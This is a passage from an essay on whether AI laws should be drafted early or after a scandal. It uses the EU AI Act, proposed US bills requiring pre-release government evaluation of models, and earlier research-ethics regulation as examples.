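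One argument against legislating early is that the law may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, though not in response to any single scandal. The draft sorted AI systems largely by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and because general-purpose models have no single intended use, legislators had to add separate rules for them before the Act passed in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

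People who favour early drafting can also cite the AI Act. Because a bill was already before the European Parliament, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models within about eighteen months of ChatGPT's release. The Act also lets the Commission fine the developers of such models from August 2026. By contrast, Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI let developers choose whether to give the government access to their models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

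Laws written in a hurry after a scandal can be worse than laws drafted before one. The hasty Dutch crackdown of 2013 did a lot of damage because officials aimed it at the wrong people. This risk is a reason to draft bills early, when there is time for objections.

Making rules early is less risky if the law settles the parts that depend least on how models work. A duty to tell an affected government about a break-in within a fixed number of days would have made sense for the Australian portal whatever the model. The same is true of rules about who may inspect a model, who publishes the results and who pays the inspectors. Regulators can set technical thresholds later and revise them. The National Research Act worked roughly like this, leaving the detailed regulations to the health department. But somebody has to keep such regulations up to date, as the department's old definition of a human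 subject shows.

Time also helps people notice what a bill would do in practice. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend that by another 30. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

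Under the 2026 bill, an agency without enough evaluators would let every model through. IVF research had the opposite problem, because it could not get federal money while the Ethics Advisory Board had no members. The bill's deadline reasonably protects companies from endless delay, but it would also allow a future government to end the reviews by cutting staff, without changing the law.

Early drafting can also favour the industry, because AI companies can afford more lawyers and lobbyists than the people their models might harm. How much a law achieves may then depend on details that nobody outside the industry follows closely. For example, an early draft of the Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft also lost the support of most Democrats because it would have overridden some state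 AI laws.

After the elections, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require companies to report more safety incidents, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. In January the Democrats will hold at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president could veto this one, so such a law will probably still need Republican support.
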